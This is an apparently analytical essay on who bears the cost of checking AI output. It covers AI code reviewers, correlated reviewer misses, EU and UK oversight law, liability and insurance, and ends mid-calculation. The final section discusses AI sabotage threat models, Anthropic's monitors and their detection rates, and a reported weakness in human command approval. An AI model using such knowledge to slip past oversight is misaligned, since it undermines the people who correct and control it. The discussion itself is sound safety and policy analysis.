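Suppose reviewers catch 40% of the planted faults in 5 minutes. If every further 5 minutes catches 40% of what remains, they will catch 64% in 10 minutes and 87% in 20. The firm can then compare the cost of the extra minutes with the damage they prevent. If detection stays near 40% however long reviewers have, the firm should spend the money on training, specialists or better tools instead. And if teams with lower targets catch more faults than teams that had to fit the same 20 minutes into their usual workload, a rule that sets only the length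 of a check will not be enough.

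## Can AI reviewers take over the cost of checking?

If extra time doesn't help people catch many more faults, a firm may do better to give some of the work to an AI reviewer, an AI system that checks output from people or other AI systems. The companies that build AI have gone furthest in doing this. They write most of their code with AI and soon ran short of people to review it. Some now sell the AI reviewers they built for themselves. These companies publish unusually detailed figures, but they have products to promote.

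### Eight times as much code to read

Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells coding tools based on them. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The number of lines still matters a great deal to reviewers, because they have to read the poor code too.

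Anthropic calls human review "a new bottleneck" and explains it with Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. For example, suppose a change used to take ten hours to write and two to review. If writing becomes eight times faster, the total falls from 12 hours to 3.25, and review grows from a sixth of the total to about three-fifths. Even if writing took no time, the whole job would be only six times faster.

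Claude now also reads proposed code changes at Anthropic before they can merge. The company studied past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that caused the incidents before they reached users.

The reviewer missed about two-thirds of these bugs. Catching a third is still a respectable result, because the bugs had got past whatever checks Anthropic had at the time. The analysis leaves out bugs that people caught in review and bugs that never caused an incident, so it doesn't measure the detection rate for bugs in general. Anthropic also doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raised, or whether engineers would have acted on its warnings.

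The growth in code could easily outweigh the benefit of AI review. If serious bugs were as common per line as before, eight times as much code would contain 5.3 times as many of them, even after the AI reviewer caught a third. To keep the number level, it would have to catch seven out of eight. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the extra code consists of exploratory tools and overdue cleanup that might never have caused an incident. Many of the company's staff also think Claude's code is now about as good as their own.

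The analysis is also limited by the kind of code it used. Anthropic describes the past bugs as mistakes that its engineers missed in code they had written. It therefore tested Claude mainly on human-written code, whereas Claude writes most of the code it reviews today.

### What a review costs

AI code review is one of the few checks with a public price. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes the company's internal review system, which it began offering to business customers in March 2026. When someone opens a pull request, several AI agents search it for bugs in parallel. They then try to confirm their findings, discard false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The average review takes about 20 minutes and costs 15 to 25 dollars, with larger changes costing more. If an engineer's time costs her employer 100 dollars an hour, a 20-dollar review costs as much as 12 minutes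 of her work.

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using the system. At 20 dollars per review, that comes to about 53 dollars for each additional pull request with a substantive comment. The 54% presumably includes comments by the AI reviewer itself, so it measures how often the system makes substantive comments, not how many faults remain.

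Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This suggests that false alarms are rare, although the figure excludes any bad comments that engineers ignored without marking. It also doesn't measure missed bugs, and a reviewer that commented only on the clearest bugs could be right 99% of the time and still miss most of them.

The system can catch things that a tired person would skip. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system for one of its services. The engineer later said they wouldn't have caught it alone. In another case, a customer was reorganising encryption code when the system found that an older bug in adjacent code was silently deleting stored keys. A person reading only the changed lines would have had little reason to look there.

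Customers can choose which projects the AI reviewer checks and set a monthly spending limit, which gives checking an explicit budget. But the AI reviewer doesn't approve changes. A person still has to spend time doing that, and the bill for the AI reviews doesn't cover it.

### A team that made human review optional

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how an OpenAI team of three engineers, later seven, built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Over five months, OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced about a million lines of code, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents, and revises the code until all the reviewing agents approve it. People may review a pull request, but they don't have to.

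Testing the product by hand then became the bottleneck, so the team also equipped Codex to do more of the testing. It can start a separate copy of the application for each change, click through it in a browser and read the error logs. When it fixes a bug, it can record one video of the failure and another of the fixed version. Engineers also rely on automatic checks that block any change that breaks the rules for how parts of the program may fit together.

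At first, rework took up much of the time the team saved on reading. The team spent every Friday cleaning up what Lopopolo calls "AI slop". At the reported average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, an eight-hour Friday is about 27 minutes of cleanup per pull request. The team later wrote its standards down as rules, and Codex now looks for violations and proposes repairs. People can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

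Lopopolo argues that when agents produce code much faster than people can read it, correcting mistakes takes little effort, while waiting holds up a lot of work. He adds that this approach would be irresponsible in a team with a low output. The harm a mistake can do seems at least as important as the rate of output. The product's users were mostly OpenAI's own staff, who could report a bug to their colleagues. A bug that stops customers paying on a shopping site, as in one of Amazon's incidents, loses the company sales until it is fixed.

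The team's users also do some of the checking, because the engineers turn users' bug reports into new documentation and rules. Lopopolo doesn't say how many faults reached them, so we can't tell whether agents reviewing agents let through more or fewer errors than human reviewers would have.

Google reports more human involvement. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review the AI-generated code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that parts of AI research and development are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

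However, an engineer can stay involved by steering an agent with a few instructions, without ever reading the code it produces. A finding that humans remain involved therefore doesn't show how much time they spend checking.

### What happened to maintainers who adopted an AI reviewer

The labs' accounts can't show what would have happened without an AI reviewer. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) comes closer by comparing maintainers of public projects who adopted one with maintainers who didn't. GitHub released an AI reviewer, Copilot Reviewer, in February 2025, and maintainers started using it at different times. The study covers 689 maintainers who adopted it and 1,902 who didn't, from March 2024 to February 2026, all working on projects written mainly in Python.

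The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a maintainer reviewed 20 pull requests a month before adopting Copilot and 26 afterwards, while maintainers who hadn't adopted it went from 20 to 24 over the same months. The estimated effect is two extra pull requests a month, because four of the six would probably have come anyway. The comparison removes lasting differences between maintainers and anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in AI-written code.

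After projects adopted AI reviewers, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. If both averages applied to the same maintainer, she would have about 25% more comments to deal with in total. Xu and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers add to the work of maintaining a project, even though they speed up parts of it.

Pull requests from human contributors jumped in the first month, then returned to their earlier level and eventually fell below the comparison group's. They also became smaller, with about 14% fewer added lines. Pull requests from bots (automated accounts) kept rising. Most of these bots follow fixed rules to do routine jobs, and AI agents' accounts submitted only 1.7% of all pull requests. The study therefore shows little about AI reviewers checking AI agents' work, although people may have submitted AI-written code through their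 own accounts.

Human pull requests were merged slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them. At any given moment, an open one was about 4% more likely to be merged if it had a Copilot review, while a bot's pull request was about 21% less likely to be merged if it had one. In a separate calculation, the advantage of a Copilot review shrank as changes got larger, though human reviewers most need help with large changes. Faster merging also doesn't prove better checking, because merging would speed up too if maintainers read less once Copilot had commented.

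The main result is less certain than the design suggests, for two reasons. Xu and colleagues don't say whether the 14% rise includes Copilot's own comments. If it does, the rise could come entirely from Copilot, and maintainers may have written fewer comments themselves. Maintainers also chose when to adopt the reviewer, and some might have turned it on because they expected a busy few months. The method would then attribute the extra activity to Copilot.

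Even if Copilot caused the increase, more pull requests can mean that a project is getting more done. The study counts pull requests and comments, not hours, so it can't show whether each review became quicker. It does give a reason to doubt that an AI reviewer simply takes over part of a fixed amount of work, because the amount of work can change too.

### Correct comments that nobody needs

An AI reviewer's comments create work, because somebody has to read each one and decide whether it matters. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 reviewed pull requests from a public collection of AI agents' work. Its main comparison used those that had received comments but no formal verdict. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only AI reviewers had commented on, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only humans had commented on.

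They then looked at the 98 pull requests that projects had closed without merging after comments from AI reviewers alone. They counted a comment as "signal" if it contained keywords for important matters such as crashes, security holes or slow performance, and checked the matches by hand. In 60.2% of these pull requests, signal made up no more than 30% of the comments. Signal averaged about 20% of Copilot's comments across 24 pull requests.

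Chowdhury and colleagues take this as evidence that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, but their data can't show that. They measured signal only in abandoned pull requests, so we don't know whether the comments on merged ones were any better. No human commented on these 98 pull requests, and if nobody on a project is interested in a change, it is likely to be abandoned whatever the AI reviewer writes. The keywords may also miss useful comments that are worded differently.

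An earlier large-scale analysis that the paper cites found that developers acted on 60% of comments from human reviewers but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from AI reviewers, depending on the tool. At those rates, developers read from about five to more than a hundred AI comments for each one that leads to a change.

This can fit with the very low error rate Anthropic reports, because a comment can be correct and still not be worth acting on. Anthropic's product is also newer than the tools in that analysis, and its agents filter their findings before anyone sees them. A fair comparison would need data on how often Anthropic's customers change their code in response to comments. The company shows customers an acceptance rate on a dashboard, but its announcement doesn't give the average.

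### When the reviewer misses what the author missed

A firm might hope to solve the problem of missed faults by adding a second AI reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same things. If each reviewer misses a share $m$ of faults, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

In the earlier invented example, 20 of 100 outputs were faulty. Suppose the outputs are code changes and the first AI reviewer catches 60% of the faults, so 8 get through. The firm then pays 20 dollars each for a second review of the 88 changes that passed, or 1,760 dollars. The second reviewer would also catch 60% of the faults if it worked alone, and neither reviewer raises false alarms.

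| Correlation between misses | Extra faults caught | Faults still left | Cost per extra fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.8 | 3.2 | $367 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 5.6 | $733 |
| 1 (identical) | 0 | 8 | Nothing caught |

In the last row, the firm has two approvals for every change but is no safer than with one. Testing the two reviewers separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would look equally good.

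The same thing can happen between the AI that writes the code and the AI that reviews it. If a model misreads an ambiguous instruction, a reviewer built on the same model may well misread it too and conclude that the code is correct. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that AI reviewers often check code from their own provider's models. The detection rate for code that Claude wrote could therefore be lower than a rate measured on human-written code, such as the one-third at Anthropic.

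Xu and colleagues cite two studies from other fields that give some reason to worry. A 2026 paper by Baumann and colleagues on academic peer review found that AI reviewers' evaluations vary less than those of human reviewers, and that superficial rewriting with AI could change the AI reviewers' scores. *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that language models consistently prefer machine-generated CVs to human-written ones. Neither study directly measures shared misses in code. Reviewers can agree because they are all right, and a model can prefer a style of writing without overlooking bugs.

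Anthropic's measurements depend on AI judges too. It reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another Claude model judged whether the sessions succeeded. Anthropic did check for bias in a different test, where a Claude judge compared models' suggestions with a researcher's next step. The judge preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, but preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen well. So the judge doesn't simply favour Claude, but it could still miss a problem that the model it was judging had also missed.

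### Evidence that doesn't depend on opinion

Machines can test code as well as give an opinion on it. A test can show that a program crashes even if the reviewing model found nothing wrong with the code. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Someone can confirm the improvement by counting those errors before and after, without reading all the fixes, but the count wouldn't reveal new faults of another kind.

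Formal proofs, which a program can check, also don't depend on any model's opinion. But both tests and proofs can miss problems if the wrong things are tested or proved. At OpenAI, Codex wrote the product's tests as well as its code, so the same misunderstanding could end up in both, and the tests would pass. Tests also often miss security flaws. For example, a test of whether customers can log in won't usually reveal that unauthorised people can too. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), whom Xu and colleagues cite, showed that AI-written code can pass its functional tests and still contain vulnerabilities.

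A person can help most by writing the requirement or the tests before the AI writes the code. This usually takes less reading than a full review, and she is less likely to misunderstand the task in the same way as the model.

A reviewer from a different company should also help, since its model was trained differently. But AI companies train on much of the same public code, so the errors may still overlap. Anthropic could test this by giving another company's reviewer the two-thirds of past bugs that Claude would have missed. If it caught a third of those, the two together would catch about 56% of the total. If it caught none, paying for both would be a waste. Comparing the two reviewers on bugs in code Claude wrote would show whether Claude is worse at finding its own mistakes.

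### Who pays for an AI review

An AI reviewer moves part of the cost of checking from salaries to a computing bill. At the OpenAI team's pace of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, reviewing each one once at Anthropic's average price would cost about 50 to 90 dollars a day for every engineer. The deployer pays this openly, which is better than having staff do the checking in their own time in the evening. A deployer that also uses Claude to write the code pays Anthropic for both the code and the review.

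The engineer still has to judge the AI reviewer's comments. According to Anthropic, the reviewer finds an average of 7.5 issues on changes of more than 1,000 lines. If the engineer needs four minutes to decide whether each issue is real and worth fixing, that takes half an hour of her time, which costs 50 dollars at the rate used earlier. This is at least twice the average price of the review, though large changes cost more than average to review. On changes of fewer than 50 lines, the reviewer finds an average of half an issue, so she would need only two minutes.

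These minutes replace her own reading only if she reads less of the code than before. If she still reads every line before approving, the AI review may catch more faults, but it adds to the total work of checking. If she reads only the comments, she saves time but misses any faults the AI missed. She also learns less about the code, which will matter when something fails. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

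In an open-source project, the maintainer who judges the AI reviewer's comments may be an unpaid volunteer, even if somebody else pays for the Copilot Reviewer subscription. An employee is better off if her workload allows for the half hour this takes. If her manager has already counted the AI review as time saved, she has to find the half hour herself or approve the change without judging the comments.

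## Can law and insurance make the deploying organisation pay?

An employee who has to judge an AI reviewer's comments without enough time usually can't change her own workload, but her employer can. Laws, contracts and insurance could give the employer a reason to do so. The European Union's AI Act goes some way towards this by requiring deployers to assign suitable people to oversee certain systems, but it almost never specifies how many people or how much time.

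### What the AI Act requires

The Act's oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI that affects the safety of certain products and AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and education. The duties would almost certainly not cover the consultant's warehouse report or most office drafts.

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers how providers, the companies that supply these systems, design them. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, overrule the output and stop the system.

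The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

The two articles set a minimum number of checkers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Neither article sets a minimum time for any check, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources.

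A regulator could still argue that "necessary support" includes time. Someone with five seconds per job application can't interpret the system's output properly, however well her employer has trained her. This seems a sensible reading of Article 26, but nobody has tested it in an enforcement case because the article's duties don't apply yet.

The provider could also state in its instructions how long a proper review takes. A long review would make the product look expensive, but strict instructions would help the provider blame the deployer if something went wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers as asymmetric. The provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, which may take only a warning in the manual. The deployer or its staff have to spend time on every case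 to resist it.

Some deployers must also assess how a system could affect people's rights before they first use it. They include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers. Article 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires them to describe how often they will use the system and how they will oversee it, and to notify a regulator of the results. It does not require the assessment to state how many reviewers there will be or how many hours they will have. If a deployer expects 2,000 decisions a week and has two reviewers with ten hours each, they can spend an average of 36 seconds on each decision.

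### Later dates and older systems

The oversight duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending act that came into force in July postponed them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Systems already on the market or in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore start using a CV-screening system in November 2027 and keep using it without these duties. Companies update AI systems often, so the exemption may not last long, but that depends on which updates count as significant. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems haven't changed.

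Even deployers of ordinary AI systems must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", though the amended version of this duty says they needn't guarantee any particular level of it. Training may help the consultant recognise an invented citation, but it doesn't give her three hours to look for one. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Article 26, and these could explain what counts as enough time.

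### When a human decision counts as one

Data-protection law instead restricts decisions in which no human has taken a meaningful part. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber 825 million euros under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's software could suspend drivers automatically for suspected fraud or low ratings. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022.

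The Dutch regulator fined Uber 825 million euros over its automated blocking of drivers, and Uber has appealed. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that no human reviewed the deactivations, so the fine fell on the company and there was no individual reviewer to blame. At an assumed 50 euros an hour, the fine would have paid for 33 million half-hour reviews, presumably far more than Uber needed, though part of it was for failing to inform drivers properly (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The fine probably affects a manager's budget less than its size suggests, because it came four years after the conduct and may still change on appeal.

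Cases in which a person approves each decision without really looking at it are harder. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, has drafted a test for them. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer:

- assesses the decision before it takes effect
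- has the authority and discretion to change it
- has enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- takes the relevant data into account.

Reviewers should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count either. The organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved, but the draft sets no minimum time. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decision-making as forthcoming.

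A record can show that a trained person with the right authority opened a file before the decision but, as with code review, not whether she would have noticed a mistake. How often reviewers change the system's recommendation is more informative, but a low rate could mean either careless reviewers or an accurate system. Testing reviewers with planted faults would distinguish the two, but the draft's criteria don't require it.

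Employers may also be wrong about what their own staff do. The ICO gathered evidence on recruitment tools from over 30 employers that volunteered to talk to it. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), most of them thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that employers were using the tools to make decisions without meaningful human involvement. Volunteers aren't a representative sample, and employers with worse practices may have stayed away.

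General surveys are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. The recruitment findings are a reason to be cautious about such answers. Organisations also have an incentive to call a system "decision support", because this keeps it outside the rules on automated decisions.

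### Review everyone, or wait for complaints

UK law used to prohibit most fully automated decisions, but since 5 February 2026 it has generally allowed them with safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data.

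Suppose an employer has 10,000 applicants and a proper review of each takes five minutes. Reviewing them all takes about 833 hours. If the employer instead accepts that the decisions are automated, it can wait for applicants to challenge them. If 2% do, and each challenge takes half an hour to handle, the employer spends 100 hours.

The second option at least makes clear who decides, and half an hour of checking may catch more mistakes than five minutes would. But it shifts the first check to the applicants, who have to suspect a mistake without knowing how the system treated other applicants. Patients whose claims Cigna denies are in much the same position.

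### Does a duty to oversee make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requirements for human oversight can legitimise systems that people can't oversee in practice. An agency might hesitate to let flawed software decide who gets a benefit. If a rule requires an official to approve each decision, the agency can adopt the software and present the official as the safeguard. This falsely reassures the public while leaving the software flawed. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

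The low detection rates in experiments support Green's premise. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites another study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. Bauer argues that Article 14 requires people to be able to overrule the system, but a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether the deployer assigned and trained someone.

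The AI Act partly answers Green. Article 14 treats oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are met, so a deployer can't use a human approver to excuse a badly designed system. The Act also identifies automation bias as a problem, unlike many rules that only require a human in the loop. Green's objection still applies if nobody measures whether the oversight works. A deployer could address this by testing its reviewers on known faults before deploying the system, and abandoning the system if they miss too many.

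The second criticism is that a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the system and the organisation behind it. The social workers who are fully accountable for AI-written notes but have had little training or guidance could easily end up in this position.

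Article 26 should reduce this risk, because a person with authority, training and support has more control. But if an error gets through, the deployer could also use its records against her. It could show that it assigned a competent, trained person with the power to stop the system, and conclude that the failure must be hers. The records may not show her caseload, which is the fact most likely to excuse her.

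### A named person with something to lose

Defenders of personal accountability can reply that someone needs a reason to check. If no particular person is responsible, everyone can assume that somebody else has checked, as the lawyers in *Lacey* did. Making one person liable gives her more to lose from missed errors, so she should check more.

The invented figures used earlier show when this works. Each minute of checking costs the worker 1 dollar, seven minutes of checking reveal half of all faults, and 10% of the AI's reports are faulty. If she loses 1,000 dollars for every fault she misses, her total cost is lowest if she checks each report for 23 minutes, which cuts the share of reports that go out with a fault from 10% to 1%.

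Now suppose her employer allows five minutes. About 6% of reports will go out with a fault, and she can expect to lose 61 dollars on each report she signs. If she handles 20 reports a week, she can avoid most of that loss by working six extra hours unpaid, in which case the liability improves the checking at her expense. She could also ask for higher pay or refuse the role. The people most likely to refuse are those who understand the risk and can find other work, so the job may go to someone junior or overconfident.

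The reply fails if the faults are too hard to find. If her checking is only a twentieth as productive, the first minute reduces her expected loss by 50 cents but costs her a dollar, so checking isn't worthwhile even with 1,000 dollars at stake. She will either refuse to sign or sign without reading.

Lawyers sign their filings and risk sanctions, yet courts still find invented citations in them. Requiring a named person to sign therefore helps only if she can find the errors and has time to look. Her employer controls her time and usually chooses the system, which is a good reason to make the employer liable for errors she had no realistic chance of catching.

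Organisations may find it hard to pass responsibility for AI output to anyone else. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) proposes a theory of which AI work a firm can hand over to outside systems. If checking is cheap and responsibility is easy to transfer, the firm can buy the whole task as a component. If either condition fails, it has to keep the evidence, review and sign-off in-house. For example, a law firm might buy in AI drafting but keep control of what it files. The theory explains why the cost of checking tends to stay with the accountable organisation, but it doesn't cover whether that organisation gives its staff time to check. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate the theory with examples but don't test it on data.

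### Damages and warranties

Damages make the organisation pay for harm without prescribing how it should check. In the earlier example, a firm that bears only 200 of the 4,000 dollars of damage from a faulty report checks for about 7 minutes, but it would check for 37 if it had to pay the full amount every time. Many clients, though, never notice the fault or can't prove what caused the loss. If only one loss in five leads to a payment, the firm's expected cost per fault is 800 dollars, so it checks for 21 minutes and 1.25% of reports go out with a fault, compared with 0.25% at 37 minutes.

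The EU had planned to make such claims easier. Bauer reports that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025 and has nothing planned to replace it. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, will help some claimants by creating duties to disclose evidence and letting courts presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes this too hard to prove. But product liability mainly applies to the makers of defective products, so a client with a bad warehouse report would normally have to rely on its contract with the consultant's firm.

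That contract could include a warranty about the process, such as a promise that a named person will open every cited source. The client would need some evidence that she had done so, perhaps a list of the passages she found. Or the firm could promise a result and refund part of its fee for each false citation. This gives the firm a reason to check well, but the firm refunds nothing unless somebody finds the fault, so the client still has to do some checking or pay an auditor. A contract with both promises would cover more of the risk but cost more.

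### What insurance changes

If an insurer pays for all the damage, the firm has little financial reason to prevent it. Some insurers have begun to remove this cover, which restores the incentive. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) reports that general liability policies started to carry exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Around the same time, other insurers began selling policies specifically for AI liability, with limits in the tens of millions.

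The exclusions may matter less for office work than they seem to. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and damage to property, while professional indemnity insurance covers bad advice, so an exclusion in a general liability policy wouldn't by itself leave the consultant's firm uninsured for the warehouse report. Where an exclusion does apply, a firm with assets has more to lose and should check more. If a large claim would bankrupt the firm, the client bears much of the loss.

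Insurers could also keep the cover and charge less to firms that check well. Suppose a careless firm spends 7 minutes on each report and causes 200 dollars of expected damage, while a careful one spends 37 minutes and causes 10 dollars. The extra half-hour costs 30 dollars. If the insurer charges both firms the same premium, the careful firm pays for the extra checking and the insurer gets the benefit. In the next table, the insurer sometimes audits a firm and then charges it a premium equal to its expected claims. Firms it doesn't audit pay a standard rate.

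| Chance of an audit | Premium saved per report, if every loss leads to a claim | Premium saved per report, if one loss in five does |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 20% | $38 | $7.60 |
| 50% | $95 | $19 |
| 100% | $190 | $38 |

*All figures are invented for illustration.*

The insurer can make careful checking worthwhile by auditing a fifth of firms if every loss leads to a claim, but it has to audit about four-fifths if only one loss in five does. A discount for checking, like damages, therefore depends on clients being able to find and prove faults. The table leaves out the cost of the audits.

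### Two theories about preserved skill

In two theoretical papers published in September 2026, Bauer examines how a firm can prove that its staff can still catch AI errors when a polished report is no longer evidence that they can. Bauer runs a compliance firm, so has a commercial interest in the subject.

A firm could promise to pay the client whenever an AI error gets through. If its staff are good at catching errors, it will rarely have to pay, so it can afford to promise more than a firm whose staff have lost the skill. The client can then treat a large promise as evidence that the firm's staff catch errors. But if an insurer covers the promise and charges both firms the same premium, the firm with unskilled staff can make the same promise just as cheaply.

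*Insuring the Fallback* puts numbers on this. Let $W$ be the firm's own capital, $K$ the amount the insurer can pay, $\lambda$ the insurer's markup and $q$ the chance that its audit reveals the firm's true skill. A guarantee can distinguish skilled firms from unskilled ones over a certain range of contract values. With the best split of risk between firm and insurer, the width of that range is proportional to

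$$W + (1+\lambda)\,qK.$$

Suppose a firm has 1 million dollars of its own, its insurer can pay 4 million, and the markup is 20%. Without audits, the expression equals 1 million, so the insurer's money adds nothing. With audits that work half the time, it rises to 3.4 million, and with perfect audits to 5.8 million. In this model, larger AI insurance policies don't help clients pick out careful firms unless insurers inspect how firms check AI output.

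The result depends on whether the audit measures real skill. Bauer suggests that insurers could examine training logs, drills and staffing rosters. These are largely records of procedure, which Bauer describes in another paper as a poor substitute for evidence of capability. An insurer would learn more by planting faults in the firm's work than by reading its training records, though the firm would have to allow this.

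*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* asks how large a promise the courts will enforce. If the client can prove only half of all faults, the firm has to promise at least twice the loss for the client to break even on average. Let $\theta_0$ be the chance of proving a fault when the system that checks the work shares no blind spots with the one that wrote it. Let $x$ be the proportion by which shared blind spots reduce that chance. The promise then has to be at least

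$$m = \frac{1}{\theta_0(1-x)}$$

times the loss. With $\theta_0$ at 50% and $x$ at 20%, it has to be 2.5 times the loss. AI reviewers that miss the same faults as the AI author therefore make guarantees more expensive as well as making checks less effective.

Courts may refuse to enforce a promise that large. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2015, English courts will not enforce a penalty for breaking a contract if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Preserving people's ability to catch AI errors might be such an interest. But in the model, courts recognise it only if they can see that guarantees distinguish skilled firms from unskilled ones, and guarantees can do that only if courts enforce large ones. The law can therefore be stable with either large guarantees or simple compensation.

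In the model, a deep and lasting withdrawal of insurance can push the law from the first state into the second. Firms can no longer fund large guarantees, so courts stop seeing any interest to protect. In one simulation, the law was still in the second state 30 periods after cover returned, although a one-period withdrawal had no lasting effect. A proof-checking program has verified that some of the mathematical conclusions follow from their assumptions, but this doesn't show that judges would behave this way. Bauer chose the values to fit legal sources instead of estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised this interest.

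Bauer also finds that such a trap does limited harm, because firms and clients can draft around it. They can make the payment part of the price instead of a penalty for breach. For example, the client might pay 80% of the fee for the warehouse report on delivery and the rest once an independent reader has confirmed the citations. Deloitte's refund worked in a similar way, since the department argued that the final instalment depended on a report of professional quality. An agreed audit would be more reliable than waiting for an academic to notice errors, but the contract has to specify who pays the independent reader.

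## What do human-in-the-loop safety arguments assume about checking?

AI developers ask the public to trust human checks when they argue that a powerful model is safe to use because people review what it does. Some present this reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Such reasoning depends on somebody having time to do the review, even if the developer never mentions it.

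Anthropic explains its reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to examine it. Its risk reports estimate how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting against their developer's intentions rather than making ordinary mistakes. A model might, for example, sabotage safety research or hide weaknesses in code.

### What Anthropic claims and what it measures

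In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophe through sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, to be "very low but not negligible". One safeguard it lists is "mandatory manual review" of code before it enters the company's shared codebases. Another is a second Claude model that looks for misaligned actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic is "reasonably confident" that the safeguards together would expose a model that attempted many acts of sabotage, though it doesn't think any one of them gives very strong assurance.

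An April 2026 risk update from Anthropic, on the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, describes human code review in the same words. In both documents, the accounts of these safeguards include test results for the AI monitors but not for the people:

| Check | What it covers | Reviewers' hours | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review code before merging | Most nontrivial code for model development and infrastructure, and some research code | Not given | Not given |
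| People approve commands that Claude wants to run | Commands outside each user's approved list | Not given | Not given |
| An AI supervisor scans Claude Code sessions | At least 10% of edits and commands for over 90% of employees | – | 91% to 100% on four sets of test cases |
| Researchers read records of agents' work that the AI has flagged | About 20 a week in February and 50 in April | Not given | Not given |

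*The third row gives the February figures.*

Anthropic writes that the review in the second row "appears to be weak" against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly every command is harmless and users stop being careful. Most users also automatically approve Claude's code changes and simple commands.

The April update gives one figure for human time. Researchers spent tens of hours reading records by hand to see whether AI graders and monitors had missed anything during training and testing. They found few important misses, which is useful evidence about the AI graders but doesn't show how well people review code.

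### From a fault to a fault stopped

According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection by a human overseer depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether she can identify them, and whether she has an intervention that works. For human review to stop a harmful output, the output must also reach her and she must examine it.

Suppose 80% of harmful outputs reach a reviewer. She properly examines 60% of those, recognises the fault in half of the ones she examines, and can stop 90% of the faults she recognises. These values are invented, but none of them looks alarming. Together they give

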